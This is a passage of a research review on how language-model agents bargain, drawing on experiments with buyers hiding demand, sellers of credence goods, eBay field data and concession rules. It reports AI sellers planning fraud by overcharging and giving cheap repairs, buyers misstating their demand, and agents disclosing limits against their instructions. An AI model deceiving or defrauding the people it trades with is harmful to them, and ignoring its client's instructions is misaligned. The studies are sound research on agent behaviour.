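A buyer with high demand might pretend that its demand is low to try to pay less. But to be believed, it has to order only about 40 units, which cuts the real surplus to $1,200. If the two sides evenly split the surplus the seller believes in, an honest buyer gains $1,080. A lying buyer pays $1,680 for 40 units, resells them for $2,400 and gains $720. If the buyer gets the same share whether or not it lies, lying earns it more than honesty only when that share is below about 20%.

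Liang and Xu judged the agents against an equilibrium from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu, which they extended to negotiations that the buyer opens. When the buyer opens, the quantity it requests reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Deals in this equilibrium take 1.25 rounds on average, where a round is one offer and the reply to it.

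Liang and Xu studied 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model played both sides of 240 negotiations. The researchers varied the buyer's demand, which side opened and how patient each agent was supposed to be, and limited each negotiation to ten rounds. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took an average of 2.98 rounds.

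| Model | Buyer's share | Rounds | Deals in which one side loses money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 2.68 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.9% | 2.43 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 3.40 | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 3.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 3.11 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 2.45 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 3.75 | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 3.26 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 2.48 | 20.0% |

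The extra rounds matter only if the client loses something by waiting. When the agents' prompts included discount factors, delay reduced the realised surplus to 66.2% of the maximum, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting, the agents talked for longer and reached equally efficient deals.

### Who took the surplus

Buyers averaged about 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The equilibrium gives buyers about 45%, so OpenAI's informed buyers did worse than that and Alibaba's did much better. If hiding demand were a strong advantage in itself, it should have helped all three groups. In self-play the same model is both buyer and seller, so we can't tell whether Qwen's buyers bargain hard or its sellers concede too easily.

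It is also doubtful that each company's models share a stable bargaining style. Without Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's average would be 60%. Liang and Xu write that the order of the three companies stays the same when agents can exchange only numbers, but in that setting their figures for individual models average 52% for OpenAI's buyers and 46% for Google's. OpenAI's buyers also averaged 53% when the retail price was $120 instead of $60. GPT-4o-mini accounted for much of the change in both cases, while GPT-5.2's share stayed near 40%.

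Patience had a clearer effect. Liang and Xu told both agents both discount factors, which are higher for a more patient side.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share | Buyer's share in equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% | 91.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% | 13.1% |

The more patient agent took a larger share when the difference in patience was large, but agents stayed much closer to an even split than theory predicts. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share barely changed.

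Opening the negotiation mattered even less. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, a difference of 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 4 in equilibrium. The difference was this small although Liang and Xu had told both agents that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder.

They attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, and almost none to who made the first offer. But all the factors in that calculation together explain only 15% of the total variation, and they don't include which company made the model.

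### Informed buyers that overpaid

Knowing its own demand helps a buyer little if it can't work out what that demand is worth. Every agent had instructions to reject money-losing deals, but among the three oldest models, one from each company, 19.2% of deals lost money for one side. The figure was 0.6% for the three mid-tier models and zero for the three flagships.

The informed side made most of these mistakes. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left a small profit. But 40 units would bring in $2,400 only if every one sold, and the buyer's expected revenue was $2,161. In the other 29 cases, the seller charged less than its costs. One asked $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make and assured the buyer that the price covered its costs.

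Sellers have an easier calculation because they only multiply the quantity by $30, while buyers have to allow for stock they may not sell. A client could prevent both errors with a few lines of ordinary code that check the profit before the agent signs.

### A correlation that looks like anchoring

When the buyer made the first offer, the correlation between the first quantity proposed and the final one was 0.911. That is higher than almost any figure from the experiments on anchoring, but it mostly reflects what the buyer knew about its own demand. High-demand buyers opened at 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers at 41.6, and both groups settled near the quantity that suited them.

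| Who opened | Buyer's demand | Quantity: correlation of first and final | Payment: correlation of first and final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | Both together | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Both together | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low | 0.269 | 0.478 |

Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation falls to about a third. The pooled correlation could be high even with little anchoring. If every high-demand buyer had opened at 77.8 units and every low-demand buyer at 41.6, no buyer could have gained or lost by opening higher than others of its type. Given how widely the final quantities varied, the correlation would still have been 0.91.

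When the seller opens, the same mistake has the opposite effect. Sellers didn't know the demand, so they proposed about 60 units to everyone, and the deals moved up towards 80 or down towards 40. The pooled correlation of 0.164 makes the seller's opening look almost irrelevant, but for the two types of buyer separately it is 0.435 and 0.269, about the same as when the buyer opens. Liang and Xu describe sellers' openings as weaker anchors, but their breakdown by buyer type doesn't support this for quantity.

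The payments are a better place to look for anchoring, because their correlations stay between 0.48 and 0.73 within each type. But these figures still combine nine models and four combinations of patience, and an impatient buyer might offer more at the start and pay more at the end without the first number influencing the second.

### Few buyers tried to hide their demand

Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the buyers' messages by what they revealed about demand. In an average negotiation, buyers truthfully revealed their demand, directly or by implication, in about half of their messages and avoided the subject in nearly all the rest. High-demand buyers gave a false impression of their demand in 4.0% of messages and low-demand buyers in 1.4%.

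When private reasoning is also counted, high-demand buyers tried to appear to have low demand in 13.8% of turns. In theory, they should do this most when they are impatient, because they then expect a small share of the surplus and have less to lose by reducing the surplus. But they did it least when they were impatient, 9.2% of the time, compared with 17.8% when both sides were patient.

The agents may have lost very little by being honest. A buyer gains from lying about demand when honesty would get it less than about a fifth of the surplus, and the average buyer got 40% even in its worst combination of discount factors. The seller also charged only slightly more per unit when demand was high ($42.35) than when it was low ($41.30), so revealing high demand did the buyer little harm.

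The seller's beliefs about demand still made some difference. In a separate test with impatient buyers, Liang and Xu varied the chance of high demand that they gave the seller. Buyers kept 44.2% of the surplus when the seller was told the chance was 30%, and 37.1% when it was told 70%. Google's and OpenAI's sellers pushed harder when they expected high demand, as they should have, but the Qwen models' shares did not change consistently with the odds.

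This suggests that a buyer gains when the seller underestimates the buyer's demand. It doesn't show how much the buyer gains by hiding its demand, because Liang and Xu never told the seller what that demand was. Running the same negotiations with an informed seller would give the missing comparison.

### A secret cost and a false one

In an early test in 2024, Deng and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra play both buyer and seller, and varied which side knew the other's limit. When neither did, the average price differed from the midpoint by about 9% of the surplus, or roughly $4 for the camera. The seller always made the first offer but gained no clear advantage from it. The seller did have an advantage when both limits were known, but a much smaller one when only the buyer knew the other side's limit, unless the surplus was large.

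The test gives no evidence that hiding its cost helps a seller. The seller did worse when it didn't know the buyer's limit but the buyer knew its cost, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues later found that the uninformed side took more. Deng and colleagues didn't set out to measure one model precisely, and newer models may behave differently from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is now several generations old.

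Kirshner, Pan and Wu, in *Talking terms*, tested four conditions, in which the supplier's cost was public, private, ambiguous or false. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* that they took the setting from a 2021 experiment with people by Davis and Hyndman, in which a retailer and a supplier agree on a quantity and a wholesale price while demand is uncertain. They ran it on several language models, in eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, and compared the results with the human results.

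The agents bargained much as people had, following simple rules about when to offer and when to concede, but they were more eager to agree. This raised the two sides' combined profit and may have made the split less equal. Kirshner and colleagues think the agents acted as if "any agreement is better than no agreement", perhaps because their training rewards cooperative answers. That could explain why agents close so many deals, but not why OpenAI's buyers and Qwen's sellers gave way in Liang and Xu's experiment.

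Both people and agents did better when the supplier's cost was public, and the agents were less efficient when it was withheld. When the supplier's agents were given a falsely high cost, they believed it. The supplier gained as a result, but the retailer lost and the combined gain fell.

Suppose a camera's seller would take $60 but tells its own agent that the limit is $80. The agent doesn't need to bluff, because it believes that selling for $75 would be a loss. If the agent settles at the midpoint between its limit and the buyer's, a buyer whose limit is $110 pays $95 instead of $85. But a buyer whose limit is $75 can't buy the camera, although a sale would have created a surplus of $15. Schelling's point that an agent can gain from instructions it can't change applies here, except that the buyer doesn't need to know about the instructions as long as the agent refuses to go lower.

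A client can also mislead its agent about patience. Liang and Xu compared sellers' earnings when the prompt gave the client's real discount factor, which is higher for more patient clients, and when it gave a different one. With a real factor of 0.7, seven of nine models earned most when told 0.9. With a real factor of 0.9, no model earned more on average when told a lower one. Results for buyers varied more, and five of the nine models earned more when the prompt understated the client's patience. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so a client that copied those settings would probably gain less.

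### A seller that knows what the buyer needs

A camera that won't focus may need cleaning or an expensive new part, and often only the repairer can tell which. Economists call such services credence goods, because customers have to take the seller's word for what they need. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for these services with GPT-5.1 playing every role.

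Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only the small problem. An expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and each buyer picks a seller or walks away with 1.6. Buyers can't haggle, so the experiment tests how sellers use information that buyers lack, not how they bargain.

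A seller can cheat in three ways. It can give the cheap treatment for a large problem, give the expensive treatment for a small one, or give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Erlei and Meub compared three markets. The first had no rules. In the second, buyers could see which treatment they got, which rules out overcharging. In the third, sellers were liable and had to solve the problem. Some sellers were given no objective, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximise the total payoff of both sides.

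The table shows the average prices of the cheap and expensive treatments in markets that ran only once, and whether anyone bought. Each result comes from 50 simulated markets.

| Seller's objective | No rules | Visible treatment | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None stated | 5 and 8, no buyers | 4 and 7, all bought | 8 and 8, all bought |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, no buyers | 5 and 9, no buyers | 8 and 8, all bought |
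| Fairness | 4 and 8, no buyers | 6 and 8, no buyers | 6 and 8, all bought |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6, nearly all bought | 2 and 3, all bought | 2 and 6, all bought |

Without rules, sellers given no objective and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer who paid 8 for a treatment that works half the time would lose 3 on average, so buyers were right to stay away, and these sellers earned nothing by hiding which treatment they gave. Sellers told to be fair were mostly honest, but they found no customers either because buyers couldn't tell them from the others.

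Making the treatment visible didn't solve the problem, though in theory it should have. A seller that earns the same margin on both treatments has no reason to give the wrong one, so buyers who work this out can trust it. The buyers didn't seem to reason this way. They all bought at prices of 4 and 7, where the seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, and so gains by always giving the cheap one. Nobody bought at 5 and 9, where both margins are 3, though the sellers charging those prices planned to cheat anyway.

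Liability brought every buyer into the market because it guaranteed a working repair. Sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers. At a price of 8, a buyer gains 2, barely more than by walking away, while a seller that provides the needed treatment gains 4 on average. Sellers' private information explains only part of this uneven split, because competition should have brought the price down to 5 even if every seller overcharged.

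The sellers' instructions affected their honesty more than the rules did. Telling them to care about fairness or total payoff removed nearly all the fraud, apart from some unnecessary expensive treatments. Sellers told to care about total payoff charged so little that they lost money, so no business would give its agent that instruction as it stands.

### Cheated buyers that still came out ahead

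Erlei and Meub then let the same agents trade for 16 rounds. The table shows results from markets that had no rules and where buyers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next, along with results from people in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Sellers | Large problems given the cheap treatment | Overcharging | Seller's profit per round | Buyer's profit per round |
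| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 79% | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99.4% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | -0.01 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% | -0.82 | 6.23 |

The human sellers' profit is not quite comparable, because they also received 1.6 when they had no customers. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff cheated almost everyone, yet buyers earned nearly twice as much as the sellers. Competition took away most of what the sellers could gain from their secret, as prices fell over the first few rounds and most buyers went to the cheapest seller. The low price made up for the bad repairs.

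The effect of letting buyers recognise individual sellers depended on the sellers' instructions. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, recognition cut the buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have had by never buying. When sellers had no stated objective, it raised those earnings from $103 to $184. Recognition should help honest sellers, but buyers in the first case kept returning to sellers that had cheated them, so those sellers lost little by being recognisable.

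Making the treatment visible also helped less reliably with AI agents than with people. It raised the share of possible gains realised from 13% to 34% in the human experiment, but lowered it from 47% to 9% with GPT-5.1 sellers that had no objective.

These results come from one model, with 15 markets in each condition of the repeated game. In every condition where sellers weren't liable, Erlei and Meub also reminded them that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model could take that as a hint to cheat, and running the same markets without the reminder would show how much of the fraud depends on it.

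### Which secrets paid

The clearest gain from hiding a fact came from the false cost in Kirshner and colleagues' experiment, where the client hid the true cost from its own agent as well as from the other side. Deng and colleagues' seller gained no clear advantage from merely keeping its cost secret. Buyers did not consistently gain from hiding their demand, since the informed side's share of the surplus ranged from 38% to 91% depending on the model. In a single round without rules, sellers earned nothing from knowing what the buyer needed. Buyers avoided all sellers except those told to maximise the total payoff, and those sellers lost money. Over 16 rounds sellers did benefit from the knowledge, but the self-interested ones earned more than their buyers only when buyers could recognise them.

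## How agents concede and when they fail to agree

After the opening offers, each side has to decide how much to concede, when to stop and whether to walk away. The best evidence on how people do this comes from eBay, where sellers can list an item at a fixed price and invite offers. Each side can make up to three offers, and the other side has 48 hours to accept, decline or counter each one.

Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed 25.4 million of these exchanges, over goods that sellers listed for up to $1,000 in 2012 and 2013. Buyers opened at 61% of the list price on average, and goods that sold through haggling went for 73%. For a camera listed at $130, that would mean a first offer of $79 and a sale at $95. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined 40%.

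Only 45% of the eBay exchanges ended in a sale. Some failures did no harm, because no price would have suited both sides. But in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen estimate that for the median product, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Language-model agents seem more eager to agree, closing more than 95% of feasible deals in many experiments. However, eBay buyers can often find something similar elsewhere, and most experiments give agents no such alternative.

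### Meeting halfway

People on eBay often propose a price halfway between the last two offers. If the camera's seller asks $130 and the buyer offers $50, the halfway price is $90. The halfway price was sellers' most common first counteroffer. In later counteroffers, they most often lowered their price barely or not at all, and the halfway price was the second most common choice.

Offers halfway between the two sides' positions were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than their generosity alone would predict. Backus and Tadelis (2020) report in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* that these offers even did better than slightly more generous ones. A buyer who had offered $50 to a seller asking $130 would therefore have a better chance with $90 than with $94.

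The halfway point depends on the offers, not on what the good is worth to either side. If the seller had asked $170, halfway would have been $110, which is the buyer's limit. Backus and Tadelis point out that a bargainer who expects the other side to split the difference should start with an extreme figure. Splitting the difference isn't necessarily a mistake, though. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found the same preference in seven settings, including rickshaw fares and trade tariffs, and showed that it can be part of an equilibrium.

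People also tend to answer larger concessions with larger ones. The table shows the average change from one offer to the next in exchanges that ended when the seller answered the buyer's second offer.

| Seller's answer | Average list price | Seller's average concession | Buyer's average concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | About $120 | $13.37 | $11.58 |
| Declined | About $200 | $5.64 | $14.31 |

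Backus and colleagues note that these failures followed very small concessions by the seller, although the buyer had conceded more in dollars than in the successful exchanges. The goods were also more expensive, and both sides conceded a smaller share of the list price. The seller conceded 3%, compared with 11% in the successful exchanges, and the buyer 7%, compared with 10%. The sellers may have been stubborn, or their minimum prices may have been too high for any deal. When the buyer ended the exchange, concessions were about the same size whether the buyer accepted or declined.

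More experienced traders conceded less, but the effect was tiny. In their second offers, buyers with twice as much experience closed less of the gap to the seller's price, by under one percentage point. Patience seemed to matter more. Buyers of used goods who later chose the slowest shipping paid less, by about 6 to 7% of the good's usual price.

The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) lists two habits that existing theories can't explain: making gradual, reciprocal concessions, and haggling for several rounds before giving up.

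### Stubborn and yielding rules

Programs negotiated with each other long before language models existed, and their designers had to write down exactly how they should concede. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) described rules for agents that bargained over services, such as checking a customer's credit for British Telecom. A rule could base concessions on the time left, the resources available or the opponent's behaviour. An agent could combine the rules and change their weights during the negotiation, for example by imitating its opponent at first and giving more weight to the time left later.

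The best-known rules depend only on time. The agent moves from its opening price to its limit, and reaches the limit exactly at the deadline. In a version that TU Delft publishes as code, the fraction of the distance it has conceded is:

Fraction conceded = t^(1/e)

Here t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, and e determines how the agent's rate of concession changes over time. If e is 1, the rate is steady. A small e makes the agent stubborn (researchers call this Boulware), and a large e makes it yielding (a conceder).

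Suppose the camera's seller opens at $130 and will accept no less than $60, while the buyer opens at $50 and rises steadily to its limit of $110.

| Time used | Stubborn seller (e = 0.2) | Yielding seller (e = 5) | Buyer (e = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $130 | $130 | $50 |
| 20% | $130 | $79 | $62 |
| 40% | $129 | $72 | $74 |
| 60% | $125 | $67 | $86 |
| 80% | $107 | $63 | $98 |
| 100% | $60 | $60 | $110 |

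The seller names a price first in each round, and each side accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. The yielding seller sells for $72 in the third round. The stubborn seller holds out until the buyer offers $98, then accepts because its own next price would be $60. But if the talks ended without agreement after the fourth round, the stubborn seller would still be asking $125 while the buyer offered $86, and both sides would lose the deal.

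A worse weakness of both sellers is that a buyer who knew the rule could keep repeating $50 until the deadline and then buy the camera for $60. Researchers still use such rules as benchmarks. In March 2026, a Boulware agent ranked above a steady one on the leaderboard of the Automated Negotiation League (2026), a competition for negotiating programs.

On average, concessions on eBay were close to the steady rule. Their size hardly changed from one offer to the next, and the final price was roughly where the two sides' early offers would have met if each side had kept conceding at the same rate. But each side made at most three offers, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

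### Measuring how agents concede

A time-dependent rule of this kind can speed up or slow down, but it can't describe an agent that holds firm, moves quickly and then holds firm again. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The other letters describe the negotiator:

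- d is the middle of the range over which the offers move;
- b is half the width of that range;
- a is the pace of the concessions, with a negative value for falling offers;
- c controls the timing, since offers change fastest at turn c/a.

For example, with d = 95, b = 35, a = −1 and c = −3, the camera's seller starts at about $130. It asks $122 at turn 2, $95 at turn 3 and $68 at turn 4, and reaches about $60 by turn 6.

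Shah and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. Burstiness multiplies a and b, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, and shows how fast the offers move at their fastest. The Concession-Rigidity Index depends on how much of the negotiation the fast stretch takes up:

Rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is roughly the length of the fast stretch. A score near 1 means the concessions come in a short burst, and a score near 0 means any concessions are spread out. The seller in the example scores 0.78 over six turns.

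Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The human results come from a 2023 experiment that used the same house.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share | Burstiness (buyer, seller) | Rigidity (buyer, seller) |
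| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.29, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.11, 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.27, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.01, 0.58 |

People typically split the surplus evenly, while two of the models gave all of it to the buyer. Prices barely changed when the agents could exchange only numbers.

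GPT-4.1-mini's buyers were probably not too compliant, though Shah and colleagues interpret their low rigidity as a sign that they were. These buyers' offers centred on $225,000, and they typically paid $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The rigidity index measures when concessions are made, not how large they are, so a buyer that hardly moves can score close to zero. The sellers gave way, and those running on three of the models, including GPT-4.1-mini, often revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

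### Agents that ignored their leverage

Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts to put one or both sides in a strong or weak bargaining position. A strong seller had plenty of interest and no need to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell during a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with other options, and a weak one had a growing family and no other house in view. The table gives median prices when only one side's position differed from neutral and the agents had a description of the house and recent sales nearby.

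| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Strong sellers didn't get more than weak ones with any model, although they should have, and with o4-mini the weak seller got $8,700 more. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers did noticeably better when strong. Most prices were at or close to one side's limit, although GPT-4.1-mini's were less extreme.

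The description of the house affected the price more than leverage did. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios without the description and $230,000 to $233,800 with it. One of the recent sales was of a similar-sized house for $233,600, which gave sellers a good argument for a high price.

The prompts may also explain why prices ended up at the extremes. The published buyer prompts set a target of $225,000, which was the seller's limit, and the weak seller's prompt gave a preferred price of $240,000, which was above the buyer's limit. An agent that pursued its target would push the price to one end. By contrast, the agents were only told about the leverage. It changed neither side's limit, and they lost nothing by waiting.

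Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to show this. Some newer models do concede less when their bargaining position is stronger. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Google's flagship model, acting as the buyer, conceded $7.60 a unit when the seller was more patient and $2.10 when the buyer was. Alibaba's conceded $5.50 to $6.70 regardless of which side was more patient.

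### Warm agents and dominant ones

How an agent talks can also affect whether the other side stays in the negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this at MIT with a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. Each agent met every other agent in its round twice in each scenario, for a total of 180,098 negotiations, about 116,000 of them in the final round.

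Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both.

Warmer agents reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for their weaker terms. In negotiations over price alone, warmer agents also claimed more value overall, counting each impasse as zero.

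Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. In price negotiations, they did better even counting the ones that ended without a deal. In negotiations over several issues, dominance had no clear effect on total points because the lost deals offset the better terms.

The published paper's press release, MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It reached deals, claimed value and left its opponents satisfied. Some entries got opponents to disclose private figures, which helped at least one of them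 claim a lot of value but left its opponents dissatisfied.

This evidence suggests that an agent should be warm but firm on price, but it doesn't prove that warmth causes more deals. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't control how warm each prompt was, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice about when to settle. A stronger test would be to rewrite only the tone of each prompt and run the tournament again. The result may also depend on how GPT-4o-mini responds to friendly language, since every agent negotiated against that model.

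In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as cautioning that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other is rude.

Related evidence comes from people bargaining on eBay's German site, which began letting desktop users attach messages to their offers in 2016. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) found that this reduced failed negotiations by 14% among those who used the messages. The effect took several weeks to develop, apparently because sellers were learning what to write. Backus and Tadelis report that experienced sellers were polite but not effusive, and warned buyers about fees they might not expect.

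### Why agents can be both stubborn and eager

In the house sales, GPT-4.1-mini buyers hardly moved from $225,000, while the sellers lowered their prices to match. Both sides ran on the same model, so the difference must have come from the role, the target and the rest of the prompt.

A prompt can make an agent more stubborn, but not necessarily as stubborn as a program with fixed rules. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a broker bargained with simulated freight carriers, some run by language models and others by fixed rules. Carriers of the "hardliner" type were supposed to open very high, concede slowly and walk away in the eighth round. The language-model hardliners reached deals more often than the rule-based ones, probably because they sometimes kept negotiating when they should have left.

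Models also differ in how they concede. In one negotiation that Zhang and colleagues describe, a Gemma 4 31B seller opened at 75, came down once, to 68, and closed the deal in two rounds. In another, a GPT-5.4 seller came down from 55 to 34.9 in small steps over several rounds, then accepted the buyer's offer. These are single examples, but they show that a long negotiation doesn't necessarily mean a stubborn agent. Flagship models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also took more rounds than theory predicts, although nearly every negotiation in that study ended in a deal.

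Information can make agents bargain harder or more softly. Agents that knew the other side's limit made softer offers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, but a list of recent house sales helped GPT-4.1-mini sellers hold out for higher prices.

### Habits an opponent could exploit

The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained are the clearest example of exploitation, because they learned that weak buyers give in to high demands. "The Art of the Deal" found that such demands would work less well against opponents that walk away.

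In Bianchi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, GPT-4 tended to split the difference, which gives the other side a reason to open with an extreme offer. The sellers who opened high in Takenami and colleagues' study may have profited because buyers split the difference, or because the sellers conceded more slowly. On eBay, the success of halfway offers suggests that a buyer can sometimes pay less by offering the exact midpoint between the two sides' latest offers instead of slightly more, but nobody has shown this by assigning offers at random.

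Other habits look exploitable, but the evidence is thinner. Oh and colleagues observed a small model lowering its own bid, which gives the seller good reason to wait for the higher bid to return. An agent that ignores its leverage could give a weak opponent as good a price as a strong one. Shah and colleagues found results suggesting that this happens, but didn't test whether an opponent could deliberately exploit it.

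Code that checks each deal before the agent signs could also enforce a walk-away point. But code that set the pace of concessions would have the same weakness as the time-dependent rules, because an opponent that worked out the schedule could wait for the lowest price.

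## What stronger agents take from weaker ones

An agent that gives in to high demands loses little to an opponent that gives in just as easily, but it could lose far more to a better bargainer. To measure how much more, researchers change only the model and keep the goods, the rules and each side's information the same, so that any change in the price comes from skill rather than information.

### Phones, cars and houses

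In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of this kind in a consumer setting. They collected 100 real products from three markets (electronics, vehicles and property) and used 50 in the main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost, where no sale made sense, to 20% above the retail price. The buyer made the first offer, and the agents had up to 30 rounds.

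Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. On price, o3 was the strongest in both roles, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. To see what a weak agent costs its client, Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with three weaker models on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

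| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

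Weak buyers seem to lose much less than weak sellers, but they also have less to lose. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled 6.1% below the retail price, so a buyer that paid full price would have paid only 6.5% more. As a buyer, GPT-3.5 got about half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 did.

Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lower profit, but their percentages measure the fall in price, so the loss of profit is larger. Suppose a shop paid $100 for a camera and lists it at $130. At the discounts in the table, a DeepSeek-R1 buyer would pay about $122 if DeepSeek-R1 were selling and about $107 if GPT-3.5 were. That 12% drop in price cuts the shop's profit by about two-thirds. In the full experiment, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much.

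GPT-3.5 did badly as a seller even when the buyer wasn't a strong model. The discount it gave varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller model.

Total profit also depended on how many deals a seller completed. Sellers running on GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but completed fewer deals than average, as did those running on o3. Sellers running on GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit because they combined good prices with a good deal rate.

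### Deals the client had ruled out

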